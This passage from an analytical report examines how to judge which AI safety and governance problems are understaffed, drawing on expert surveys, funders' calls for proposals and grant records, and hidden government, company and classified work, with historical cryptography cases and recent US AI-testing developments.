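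The count of existing efforts also has two weaknesses that the formula magnifies. Two part-time researchers and a programme with 50 engineers each count as one effort, because Gekker and colleagues had no information about size. The count also includes only efforts with a public trace, and missing one distorts the score most when a project has few known efforts. A project with an average importance of 40, an effort of 2 and no known efforts scores 40 ÷ (2 × 1) = 20. If a government team were secretly working on it, counting that team would halve the score to 10. For a project with nine known efforts, counting a tenth would lower the score by only about 9%.

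Gekker and colleagues also used an unusual scale for the importance scores, converting ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. This matched the descriptions that raters saw, and it corrects a fault of the ordinary 1-to-5 scale, on which a vital project can count for at most five times as much as a worthless one. But the conversion also lets a few enthusiasts decide the order. If seven people give a project a 4 and three give it a 5, the converted average is 37. If one of the seven switches to a 5, the converted average rises by 24%, to 46, while the ordinary average rises only from 4.3 to 4.4.

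Irregular, whose staff helped plan the interviews and the workshop, also had an interest in the study's outcome because it sells red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict in detail, and RAND told its independent reviewers about it and asked them to look for its effects. The ratings also came from outside experts. The conflict doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, but a funder should want a second source before relying on it to pay for more red-teaming standards.

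### Ratings of danger

The largest of the recent surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers risks instead of projects. It reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. This process removes some disagreements caused only by misread definitions, and it keeps the most famous participant from determining the result.

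For each risk they felt qualified to judge, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five most severe risks if organizations and governments take no further measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe |
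|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The probabilities are averages of personal opinion, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than trained forecasters do. The differences between the risks are more useful to a funder than the levels, but the first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points, so severity gives little reason to choose among these five.

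When experts rate problems as similarly severe, evidence about existing work can help separate them. Experts rated competitive dynamics and the concentration of power as almost equally severe, but Hung and colleagues found that twelve times as many federal documents mention the first as the second. This count is only a loose guide to staffing, and it leaves out general competition law, which bears directly on the concentration of power. Still, the comparison gives an analyst a specific subject to investigate, which the severity ratings alone could not.

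The same survey did not measure how tractable each risk is, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Experts also judged each risk on the assumption that governments and organizations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, and the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7%. Saeri and colleagues warn that this drop does not show that the risk is easy to reduce. Experts may think that measures against it would work well, or that such measures are already under way, or the estimate may have fallen further simply because it started higher. If measures are already under way, that would be a reason to send fewer people.

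### Which surveys asked about neglectedness

None of the four asked respondents how many people already work on each item.

| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Information about existing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 107 | Funding for 53 goals | None in the published list of questions |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 | Importance and tractability of 105 areas | None |
| Gekker and colleagues | 14 for importance, 7 for effort | 68 projects | Researchers' own count of public efforts |
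| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | Severity, vulnerability, responsibility and overall concern for 24 risks | None |

This omission is partly reasonable. An expert on AI liability may know everyone else who works on it but have no idea how many people study treaty inspections, and an average of 50 such guesses could be less accurate than one careful search. Experts are much better at naming the people who work full-time on their own topic. Researchers can add these names to a headcount map and use the overlap between experts' lists to estimate how many people are missing. If one expert names eight people and another independently names six, with four names in common, the formula from ecology gives 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12 people, two more than the ten on the combined list. Experts who attend the same conferences will name the same people, so the true number is probably higher.

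### Who gets an invitation

A survey's results can come only from its sampling frame, the people its organizers could have invited. Rethink Priorities invited people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance aimed at the long-term future. The experts McLean interviewed all accepted to some degree that AI could threaten human existence. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticized MIRI, so a policy that only MIRI favours would have had no advocate in the sample.

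O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who were first author on a notable paper in each area. This is a good way to find people who understand the questions, but it works least well in areas with few researchers, which are the ones a search for gaps should find. If an area has only two active researchers, the survey may get one reply or none, and the area then gets no score because it has too few ratings. The 29 areas without a score may therefore include some of the least staffed ones in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that some categories had few responses and invited 45 more experts to fill them. Respondents also suggested 16 areas that were missing from the survey's list.

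The study by Saeri and colleagues recruited more widely. The team traced 163 of its participants to 826 invitations, sent directly or on a colleague's recommendation. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Self-nomination brings in people the organizers would not have thought of, but someone who volunteers for a survey about AI risk is probably more worried about it than the average expert. 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, so the results are a weak guide to what specialists in Asia or Africa consider urgent.

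The gaps a survey identifies can depend on whom it asks and what it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed people who work on defence and security, and described the results in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 72% of them ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to American security. They saw the largest gaps in defence as institutional rather than technical: slow responses, missing legal frameworks and poor coordination. The researchers who answered O'Brien and colleagues favoured better tests and monitoring, but their survey covered only technical research, so they could not have chosen laws or institutions. Someone who read only that survey would train engineers, rather than hire the lawyers and officials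 that IST's results suggest are needed. The two groups don't necessarily disagree, because each described the part of the problem it deals with.

### Experts who favour their own field

Most people work on a topic because they think it matters, and stay partly because their career depends on it. O'Brien and Saeri both asked experts to rate only what they knew, so most ratings came from people with a stake in the subject. O'Brien and colleagues hoped this would spread the bias evenly across areas. But the bias may be uneven, because specialists in a popular, well-funded area have less reason to argue that it needs more than specialists in a struggling one. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can check whether the bias was even.

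The study by Saeri and colleagues gives some idea of the difference that expertise makes. Experts rated the severity of the risks they knew, and all of them also chose their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24. Cyberattacks and weapons came first among these concerns, with 26.8%, and the concentration of power second, with 23.5%. Both also ranked near the top in the specialists' severity ratings. But specialists were less alarmed than non-specialists about relying too heavily on AI, which came eighth among the general concerns and only twentieth in the severity ratings. Non-specialists may have been reacting to the news, or thinking of harms that the severity scale did not capture well.

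Respondents' bias toward their own field is worst when a survey simply asks them to name the most important problem. Suppose 20 of 40 respondents work on testing AI models, 15 on how models work inside, four on liability and one on treaty verification. If they all name their own topic, testing gets 20 votes and treaty verification gets one. The result is presented as a ranking of needs, but it only counts how many respondents work in each area, so the area with the fewest people comes last.

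A simple remedy is to ask respondents what they would work on if they had to leave their present topic. This keeps their knowledge of neighbouring problems and removes the option to vote for themselves. None of the four surveys in the table asked it. Suppose that the 40 respondents answer like this:

| Topic | Work on it now | Could choose it | Would move to it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | 20 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
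| How models work inside | 15 | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| Liability | 4 | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| Treaty verification | 1 | 39 | 12 | 31% |

By raw votes, treaty verification now comes first and testing last. But this overcorrects, because the 20 people who already test models could not vote for testing, while all but one of the 40 could vote for treaty verification. The share of eligible voters who chose each problem is a fairer measure, and it puts testing slightly ahead again. Still, outsiders find treaty verification nearly as attractive as testing, which has 20 times as many people. This suggests that treaty verification is understaffed, if a proper count confirms the headcounts.

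The question has its own weaknesses. People tend to choose something close to what they already do, so a problem that needs accountants will get few votes from computer scientists. They may also name whatever their colleagues have been discussing that month. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest recruiting more broadly and recording each respondent's field so that an analyst can use it when interpreting the results. The analyst can then compare how insiders and outsiders rate each area. If both groups rate an area highly, bias toward one's own field is unlikely to be the reason. Paying respondents might help with recruitment, because busy people without a cause to promote have little other reason to spend an hour filling in scores.

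Analysts who ask people which problem they would move to should also ask why they haven't moved already. "Nobody would pay me to do it" points to a lack of funding, and "I applied and they wanted an engineer" points to a shortage of a particular skill. "I tried for a year and got nowhere" suggests the problem may be hard to make progress on. "A friend in the ministry already has a team on it" points to staff the analyst's count missed.

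## Reading funders' calls for proposals and hiring

People willing to work on a neglected problem often can't until somebody pays them. Funders publish a good deal about what they will pay for, mainly in requests for proposals (RFPs), which are public invitations to apply for funding on stated subjects. A funder that lists a problem in an RFP is offering money for work on it, whereas a survey respondent who calls the problem important commits nothing. Funders also see who applies, so they know which subjects attract strong candidates and which attract nobody.

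### What a call contains

An RFP usually gives the subjects, the exclusions, the size of grants, the deadline and some account of what the funder thinks will help. A good example is Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as monitoring computing hardware and protecting model weights
- policy development, meaning proposals detailed enough for governments to debate and carry out
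- policies for leading AI companies, such as incident reporting and outside audits
- international governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis, including how advanced AI might arrive and cause harm

Coefficient Giving's call for proposals excluded governance work that was unlikely to matter much for catastrophic risk. The funder usually preferred to start with a grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, which pays for 2 to 20 people at 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 a person. It told smaller projects to try other funders first, so a problem that needed one researcher for a year was a poor fit, however neglected. It set no target for the number of grants, so readers can't infer from the call how many people it thought each subject needed.

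The selection criteria show what the funder thinks will help. Coefficient Giving looked for a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, a good track record, sound strategic judgement, awareness of what could go wrong and a reasonable budget. The list was not exhaustive, but it did not include how many people already worked on the subject. Coefficient Giving also preferred researchers at established institutions and discouraged new organizations with broad aims, so the call was unlikely to fill a gap that needed a new institution with several functions.

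By October 2024, applications had overwhelmed Coefficient Giving's staff. It kept the call open but raised its standard, and warned that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. A rejection after that date is therefore weak evidence that a project was bad or that its subject already had enough people.

The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving explained that it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. It expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing that year and thought it would probably open more governance calls at some point, so the closure did not reflect a loss of interest in governance. The gaps this funder considers most critical may no longer appear in a public call, because its staff are approaching people privately.

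### Choosing the gap first

Coefficient Giving uses the term "active grantmaking" for choosing a gap and then recruiting someone to fill it. The head of its AI governance team described the steps in a late 2025 advertisement for a recruiter. Staff outline a project or organization that would fill the gap, search for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and adapt the plan to their own strengths. This takes much more staff time than assessing incoming applications.

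The team head thought that perhaps most activities that would help the world handle advanced AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. Examples included policy work in neglected countries, ways for companies and states to de-escalate a crisis, better tracking and reporting of incidents, and technology for verifying AI treaties. A job seeker could learn more about specific gaps from this advertisement than from the call's six subject areas.

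The call, which gave an incident-tracking database as an example of a project it might fund, was still open when the advertisement listed incident tracking as a gap. The offer of money had not solved the problem, perhaps because no good applicant came forward or because the funded projects weren't enough.

In May 2026 the same team head advertised for grantmakers and mentioned dozens of projects that needed to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized auditors. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year. $30 million would pay 300 people for a year at $100,000 each, or 150 at $200,000. An unfilled grantmaking post may therefore be delaying the work of hundreds of people, even though it appears as only one missing person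 on a headcount map.

The main objection came from a former temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a programme financed by Jaan Tallinn. The commenter named five established organizations that they thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary staff investigate for a month or two and then direct millions to groups like these. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

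The team head answered that an organization may have room for more money for several reasons. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or its extra spending may do some good but too little to meet the funder's standard. It may also have had a grant recently, or be waiting for staff to review it. Most of the team's new capacity would probably go into strategy and active grantmaking, which need more time and knowledge than SFF's method. This answers the objection well for gaps where no organization exists. But in mentioning the wait for review, the team head concedes part of the objection, since a shortage of grantmakers is also delaying money for teams already at work.

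An SFF evaluator describes a different shortage. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, but says that by 2025 the fund had more high-quality applications than it could support and too little time to investigate them all seriously. SFF could be short of money while Coefficient Giving was short of promising applications, because SFF chooses among existing projects, whereas Coefficient Giving's list of gaps consists of projects with nobody to apply for them.

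Active grantmaking works only as well as the funder's list of gaps. An open call lets applicants propose problems the funder has never considered, which a private search for founders mostly doesn't allow. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warns against thinking that a funder has all the answers and can treat its grantees almost like subcontractors. It calls for staff to take responsibility for whole problems while staying open to grantees' better knowledge of local conditions.

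In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* invited founders to start AI safety initiatives and referred to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, and $2 million to $20 million to build an organization. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes the programme as being for technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it, with a list of specific ideas. If that is right, a legal or diplomatic problem could be missing from the list even though no one is working on it. Coefficient Giving also strongly recommends that founders first talk to people who might already be working on their problem, and accepts that some will decide to start a team inside an existing organization. Its list of unowned problems is therefore a starting point for a search, like other lists of open problems.

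### Job adverts and remits

When a funder looks for projects privately, its hiring is some of the best public evidence of what it wants. Ben Goldhaber, a program officer at Coefficient Giving, joined in April 2026 to work on the governance of AI companies and had previously helped start new organizations, according to the funder's staff page. A month later, its advertisement for grantmakers mentioned a company scorecard. This suggests that Coefficient Giving wanted to create new projects on company governance, though it announced no such plan, and one person's remit can also reflect that person's interests.

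When a funder makes a program officer responsible for an area, that is evidence of a gap there, but also a sign that the gap may soon shrink. A program officer who spends all year on company governance will probably find someone to fund. A job seeker who needs two years of training may finish after the founders and first employees of the funded organizations have started.

A job advert is better evidence of a shortage when the employer also reports how hiring went. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its May advert because too few people had applied, and said it often hired fewer people than planned. This doesn't show what kind of person is scarce. The commenter who raised the objection about SFF had heard that grantmakers needed about six years of experience, and complained that general appeals draw thousands of applicants whom nobody intends to hire. The team head disagreed, saying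 that generalist posts often suit recent graduates, but added that the team could hire only a limited number of them before it needed more experienced managers. Experienced managers may therefore be the scarcer group.

Funders' job adverts, like interviews with hiring managers, miss any need for which nobody has created a post. But a funder can also pay for posts at other organizations, so its adverts give earlier warning of demand. If it hires three specialists in treaty verification this year, think tanks may well advertise for verification researchers next year.

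### How a call can mislead

A funder can lose interest in a problem soon after its call for proposals closes. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning offered about $8 million to $10 million in total and closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its whole forecasting fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. Anyone who had started retraining because of that call lost the most obvious source of money within three weeks of the closing date.

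The announcement gave no reason. Coefficient Giving may have decided that forecasting tools mattered less than it had thought, which would lower k, the constant for importance and tractability. Or it may have needed the staff elsewhere, in which case k is unchanged and losing a funder makes the area more neglected. A job seeker should find out which before leaving the area or rushing into it.

A more common mistake is to treat a broad category in a call as evidence that a particular problem within it is understaffed. The governance call listed "law" as one of its six areas, but readers could not tell from it whether liability needed more lawyers than antitrust. The six areas cover most of what a governance researcher might do, so a researcher could cite the call in support of almost any project. The call also gave model evaluations as an example under two headings, although such tests are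 already very common.

A successful call also becomes outdated as it draws people to the problem. Under the logarithmic model, tripling the number of people working on a problem cuts what the next worker adds to about a third. Someone who needs a year of training should therefore go by the headcount expected after the grants, while someone who can start now can use today's. How much the gap shrinks depends on who applies, as the incident-tracking example shows.

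Coefficient Giving's call for technical safety research helped raise its giving in that area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its chief executive's letter. At $100,000 a person, the extra $111 million would pay for 1,110 people for a year, far more than the 645 in McAleese's whole technical table. Most of the money can't have become new staff within the year. Grants also pay for computing and existing salaries, and some last several years. An analyst who converts a funding increase directly into headcount will greatly overestimate how many people work in the area.

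### Comparing calls with grants

Grant records show what a funder paid for after it published a call. Subjects that a funder named repeatedly but rarely funded are often the best candidates for understaffed problems. The funder had money and wanted the work, so unless it changed its mind, it probably lacked good applicants. An analyst can find these subjects by sorting the grants under the call's headings and then reading the descriptions, because a grant under "law" may pay for anything from a conference to a draft bill.

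Public databases make this possible, though they have gaps. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders, counted 226 AI safety grants for 2025 on Coefficient Giving's grants pages, worth about $400 million. This count excludes the funder's unpublished grants, whose total value the bulletin's compiler did not know.

The funder's public pages probably leave out many grants or list them late. The chief executive's letter reports more than 200 grants in 2025 for technical safety alone. If the pages were complete, fewer than 26 grants would be left for governance, training and everything else, which seems too few for a funder with a separate governance team and an open governance call. An area with few published grants from this funder may therefore have more people working in it than the pages suggest, particularly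 if the work is confidential.

Counting grants instead of dollars causes a different error, because it treats small and large grants alike. Manifund, a platform for small and fast grants, made 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than the number listed on Coefficient Giving's pages. But Manifund's grants averaged about $26,000, for a total of $6 million, compared with an average of about $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving's. A Manifund grant might pay one person for a few months, while a typical Coefficient Giving grant could support a team.

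The largest grants can also give a poor picture of what a funder finds neglected. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million for Epoch AI. None of the three works mainly on treaty verification or incident reporting, both of which the funder's governance team had listed as gaps. Redwood and Epoch already had staff who could use the money. If no organization works on a problem, a funder can't spend $70 million on it, however important it is, so a small total may mean that the funder is still looking for someone to start one.

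### Funders with different outlooks

Reading a second funder's call can help show whether a gap exists across the field or only in the first funder's view of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which supports research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that in February 2026 the project had £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity among the fields the Alignment Project covers.

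That list is useful to a research manager because it includes disciplines that few AI policy groups recruit from. It doesn't help with work on treaties or liability, since the programme funds alignment research. Some of the money also comes from companies. OpenAI's $7.5 million was about 22% of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also gave support. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects AISI chose. Even so, a fund that depends partly on AI companies is unlikely to request proposals on halting frontier development.

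SFF does ask for such work. Its 2026 round offered $20 million to $40 million. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), an SFF evaluator, listed the restrictions on AI that Tallinn wants to support, including certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training, liability laws and global off switches. SFF also had a separate track for preventing concentrations of authority. Coefficient Giving's governance call had no heading for that, although the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated the concentration of power among the most severe risks.

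Liability appeared in both Coefficient Giving's call and Tallinn's list. Two funders with different outlooks chose it, which is some evidence that it matters, but it also means a good liability project has two places to apply. Global off switches appeared only in Tallinn's list. Coefficient Giving may have considered the idea and rejected it, or hoped that someone would propose it under international governance. A funder with a few million dollars would learn more by asking Coefficient Giving's staff about off switches than about liability.

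The contrast is greater with Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, in which ten American philanthropies offer $10 million for community-led projects. They want workers, teachers, students and artists to decide how AI affects education, jobs and culture. Most of these projects would have failed Coefficient Giving's test of relevance to catastrophic risk. Readers would conclude from this call alone that AI governance lacks trade unionists, and from Coefficient Giving's that it lacks policy analysts and lawyers. Each call reflects its funder's aims, so only someone who shares those aims should treat it as a list of needs.

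### Dependence on one large funder

Among funders concerned with AI safety, one is far bigger than the rest. These are the bulletin's estimates of what they gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
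| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Six others | $29 million | about $50 million |

Coefficient Giving's share was about 72% in 2025 and would fall to about 56% in 2026 if everyone's plans hold. The bulletin's figures are rough and count some money twice, but even large errors would leave Coefficient Giving well ahead of the others.

An adviser to wealthy donors argued in 2026 that this dependence narrows what the field notices. If one program officer doesn't see the point of a subject, no other funder may be large enough to support it. Organizations also adjust their plans before they apply. The adviser had sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Coefficient Giving never hears about the ideas dropped at that stage, so it can't tell that they are missing. The adviser wanted several funders of similar size, but admitted to a conflict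 of interest, since more large donors would mean more clients.

The strongest counterargument is that having more funders also gives a harmful project more chances to get funded. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of overlooking an important problem and a 10% chance of approving a particular harmful project. With three independent funders, the chance that all overlook the problem falls from 30% to 2.7% (0.3³), but the chance that at least one approves the harmful project rises from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). The adviser suggested that a handful of funders could limit this danger by sharing what they know. That would probably help, but they would also start to share opinions, which would make them more likely to overlook the same problems.

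Existing funders are less independent than the table suggests. Lightcone Commons, a platform that several funders share, got its initial money partly from Tallinn and from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors. It uses a selection process developed for SFF, and thezvi, who has evaluated applications for SFF, is now evaluating them for Lightcone too (thezvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). If SFF and Lightcone Commons both turn down the same subject, the two rejections may reflect one person's opinion.

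Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both fortunes depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If that value fell sharply, calls on many subjects could close in the same month, whether or not the problems still needed people.

Some countries have hardly any calls to read. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money. Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes independent organizations hard to fund even though the country has hundreds of billionaires. The article's author met plenty of talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time. An analyst who looked for gaps only in published calls would find no demand for these people.

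## Government and company work that the public record misses

The methods described so far mostly miss hidden work, which is relevant work that leaves little or no public record because it is classified, confidential or unannounced. AI governance may involve a lot of hidden work, since governments draft the rules and negotiate with one another, and companies control the models. Even government staff with public jobs are easy to leave out, and Green-Lowe excluded them all from his count.

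### Four kinds of hidden work

Classified work is secret by law. Intelligence agency staff who test whether an AI model can break into foreign networks are not allowed to tell anyone without a clearance what they found, or even that they ran the test. Outsiders can sometimes learn which agency has the task, but rarely how many people work on it.

Much government work is unclassified and stays out of the public record only because nobody has a reason to announce it. Civil servants brief ministers, draft rules that never reach a public consultation, and go on loan to other organizations (secondment). They will often describe this work to someone who asks.

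Companies keep work confidential to protect trade secrets, avoid lawsuits or stay ahead of competitors. A safety team might spend a year working out how to investigate accidents, then share its findings only with executives. Outsiders may see nothing, or only a paragraph in a system card, the document a company publishes about a new model.

Some grants and reports circulate only among people who know to ask for them. Rethink Priorities, for example, expects to approve every request for its survey results, but readers must follow a policy on sharing what they learn. Two training programmes have put the report on their reading lists, but an analyst who searches only for published figures will still miss the results, and one who has read them may not be free to repeat them. An analyst can uncover this kind of work by sending an email, but can't obtain a classified report that way.

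### Two secrets in cryptography

Cryptography offers unusually well-documented cases of open researchers misjudging what secret ones knew, because the people involved eventually told the story.

Until the 1970s, almost everyone assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, when the armed forces were struggling to manage huge numbers of keys. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody looked for an alternative because it seemed obviously impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone system in which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, even though the speaker and listener share no secret.

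In 1970 Ellis proved that ordinary encryption could in principle work in a similar way. His colleague Clifford Cocks wrote up a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson another in January 1974. Their invention is now called public-key cryptography.

Outside researchers knew nothing about the British work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman were unaware of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. An analyst who searched the open literature in 1975 would have missed at least three people working on the problem and judged it more neglected than it was. Later official accounts also disagree about who deserves credit.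 The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 system, while Ellis himself credits Cocks.

IBM and the US government shared the second secret. In about 1974 a team at IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American national standard from 1977. The design was published without the reasons for it. Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference passes through the cipher. At a crucial step the unknown key cancels out of the comparison, so patterns in the differences can reveal the key. The team built DES to resist this attack. After discussions with the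 NSA, it kept its reasoning secret, because explaining the design would have taught other countries a technique that worked against many ciphers.

Researchers who published openly rediscovered the attack between 1988 and 1990, about 15 years after IBM. Biham and Shamir describe it in full in their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, where they mention that they heard about IBM's work only shortly before the text went to the publisher.

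Outsiders had also misread IBM's silence, with many suspecting that the designers were hiding a deliberate weakness, or "trap door", when they were hiding a strength. Coppersmith admits that he is not a neutral witness, but the published results support him. Biham and Shamir estimated that their attack on DES would need about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the target.

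These two cases are famous because the secret teams were ahead, so they can't show how often that happens. In the late 1970s, open researchers also published something GCHQ had not thought of, the first public-key scheme based on the "knapsack problem", though that approach turned out to be weak.

### How large the classified literature is

The historian of science Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, tried to estimate how much classified writing the United States has. He made three kinds of comparison, mostly with figures from 2001:

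| What he compared | Classified | Open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages added in a year | 330 million, or 250 million after declassification | 60 million at Harvard's libraries | 4 to 5.5 |
| Pages held | 4 to 8 billion since 1978 | 7.5 billion at the Library of Congress | 0.5 to 1 |
| People | 4 million with a security clearance | 500,000 college professors | 8 |

Galison estimated 330 million classified pages a year by multiplying 33 million acts of classification by about 10 pages each. At that rate, 25 years would produce about 8 billion pages, or half as many if the rate grew steadily from zero. He concluded that the classified literature is five to ten times as large as the open literature.

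Only the first and third comparisons come close to supporting that conclusion. Measured by pages held, the classified literature is at most about the same size as the open one. The comparison of people is loose, since many people with clearances are soldiers or guards who write very little, and plenty of people who publish openly aren't professors. Galison also checked the total using the $5.5 billion that the government spent on protecting classified documents and a cost of $0.30 per document, and got 7.5 billion pages. But those figures imply about 18 billion documents, which would contain far more pages.

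The amount of original work behind the pages is even less certain. More than 99% of the 33 million acts were "derivative", meaning a new document used information that someone had already classified. The roughly 260,000 original acts would account for only 2.6 million pages, about 4% of what Harvard's libraries added that year. The true amount of new work lies between that figure and the total for all 33 million acts, because a derivative document can also contain new ideas.

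Galison made no claim to precision and noted that experts disagree by several orders of magnitude. Insiders' estimates are also unreliable, and a 1995 estimate of the Department of Energy's classified documents was ten times higher than one from a few years earlier. Galison's figures are still a reason to doubt that a subject close to weapons or intelligence is unstaffed just because the open literature on it is thin. But they cover every subject from nuclear weapons to troop movements, so they don't justify multiplying a headcount of AI governance by five or ten.

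### What is public about government AI teams

The public record of American AI model testing can shrink quickly. The main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allowed tests in classified environments, where evaluators from other parts of government could take part.

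The White House then had the announcement taken down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, although it went on testing them. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists an assessment of a Chinese model that came out a week after the *Journal*'s report. But an analyst who counted CAISI's publications that summer could easily have concluded that most of its staff had left.

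The reason for the halt was an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to do two things:

- develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems, with the director of the NSA deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models"
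- design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, with nondisclosure terms where appropriate

The order specifies the agencies and the deadlines but not how many people will do the work. Officials declared the framework final on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

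On security, the public record again consists mostly of instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out what each agency must do and by when, including a joint clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, due by 2 July. A programme that has been ordered to expand may still have few staff. The Tech Force, which the executive order expands, began recruiting technology specialists in December 2025 but had taken on only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One (2026).

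Official documents give even less detail on international talks. NIST lists representing American interests abroad as one of CAISI's tasks but gives no staff numbers. CAISI also has a memorandum with the UK's AISI on sharing research and tests, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither source shows whether anyone in the American government works on treaty verification.

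The organization chart is also changing quickly. In October 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported on a new White House group with no statutory authority. Its 120-day remit includes a review of how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so anyone planning a project on incident reporting should first find out what the group is doing. The administration also planned to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, so a headcount map from the previous month would put them in the wrong place.

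Britain's AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be a chief AI officer at GCHQ. Outsiders can tell from this that GCHQ had enough AI work to give someone that title, but not whether it employs 20 people on AI or 500.

### Indirect evidence

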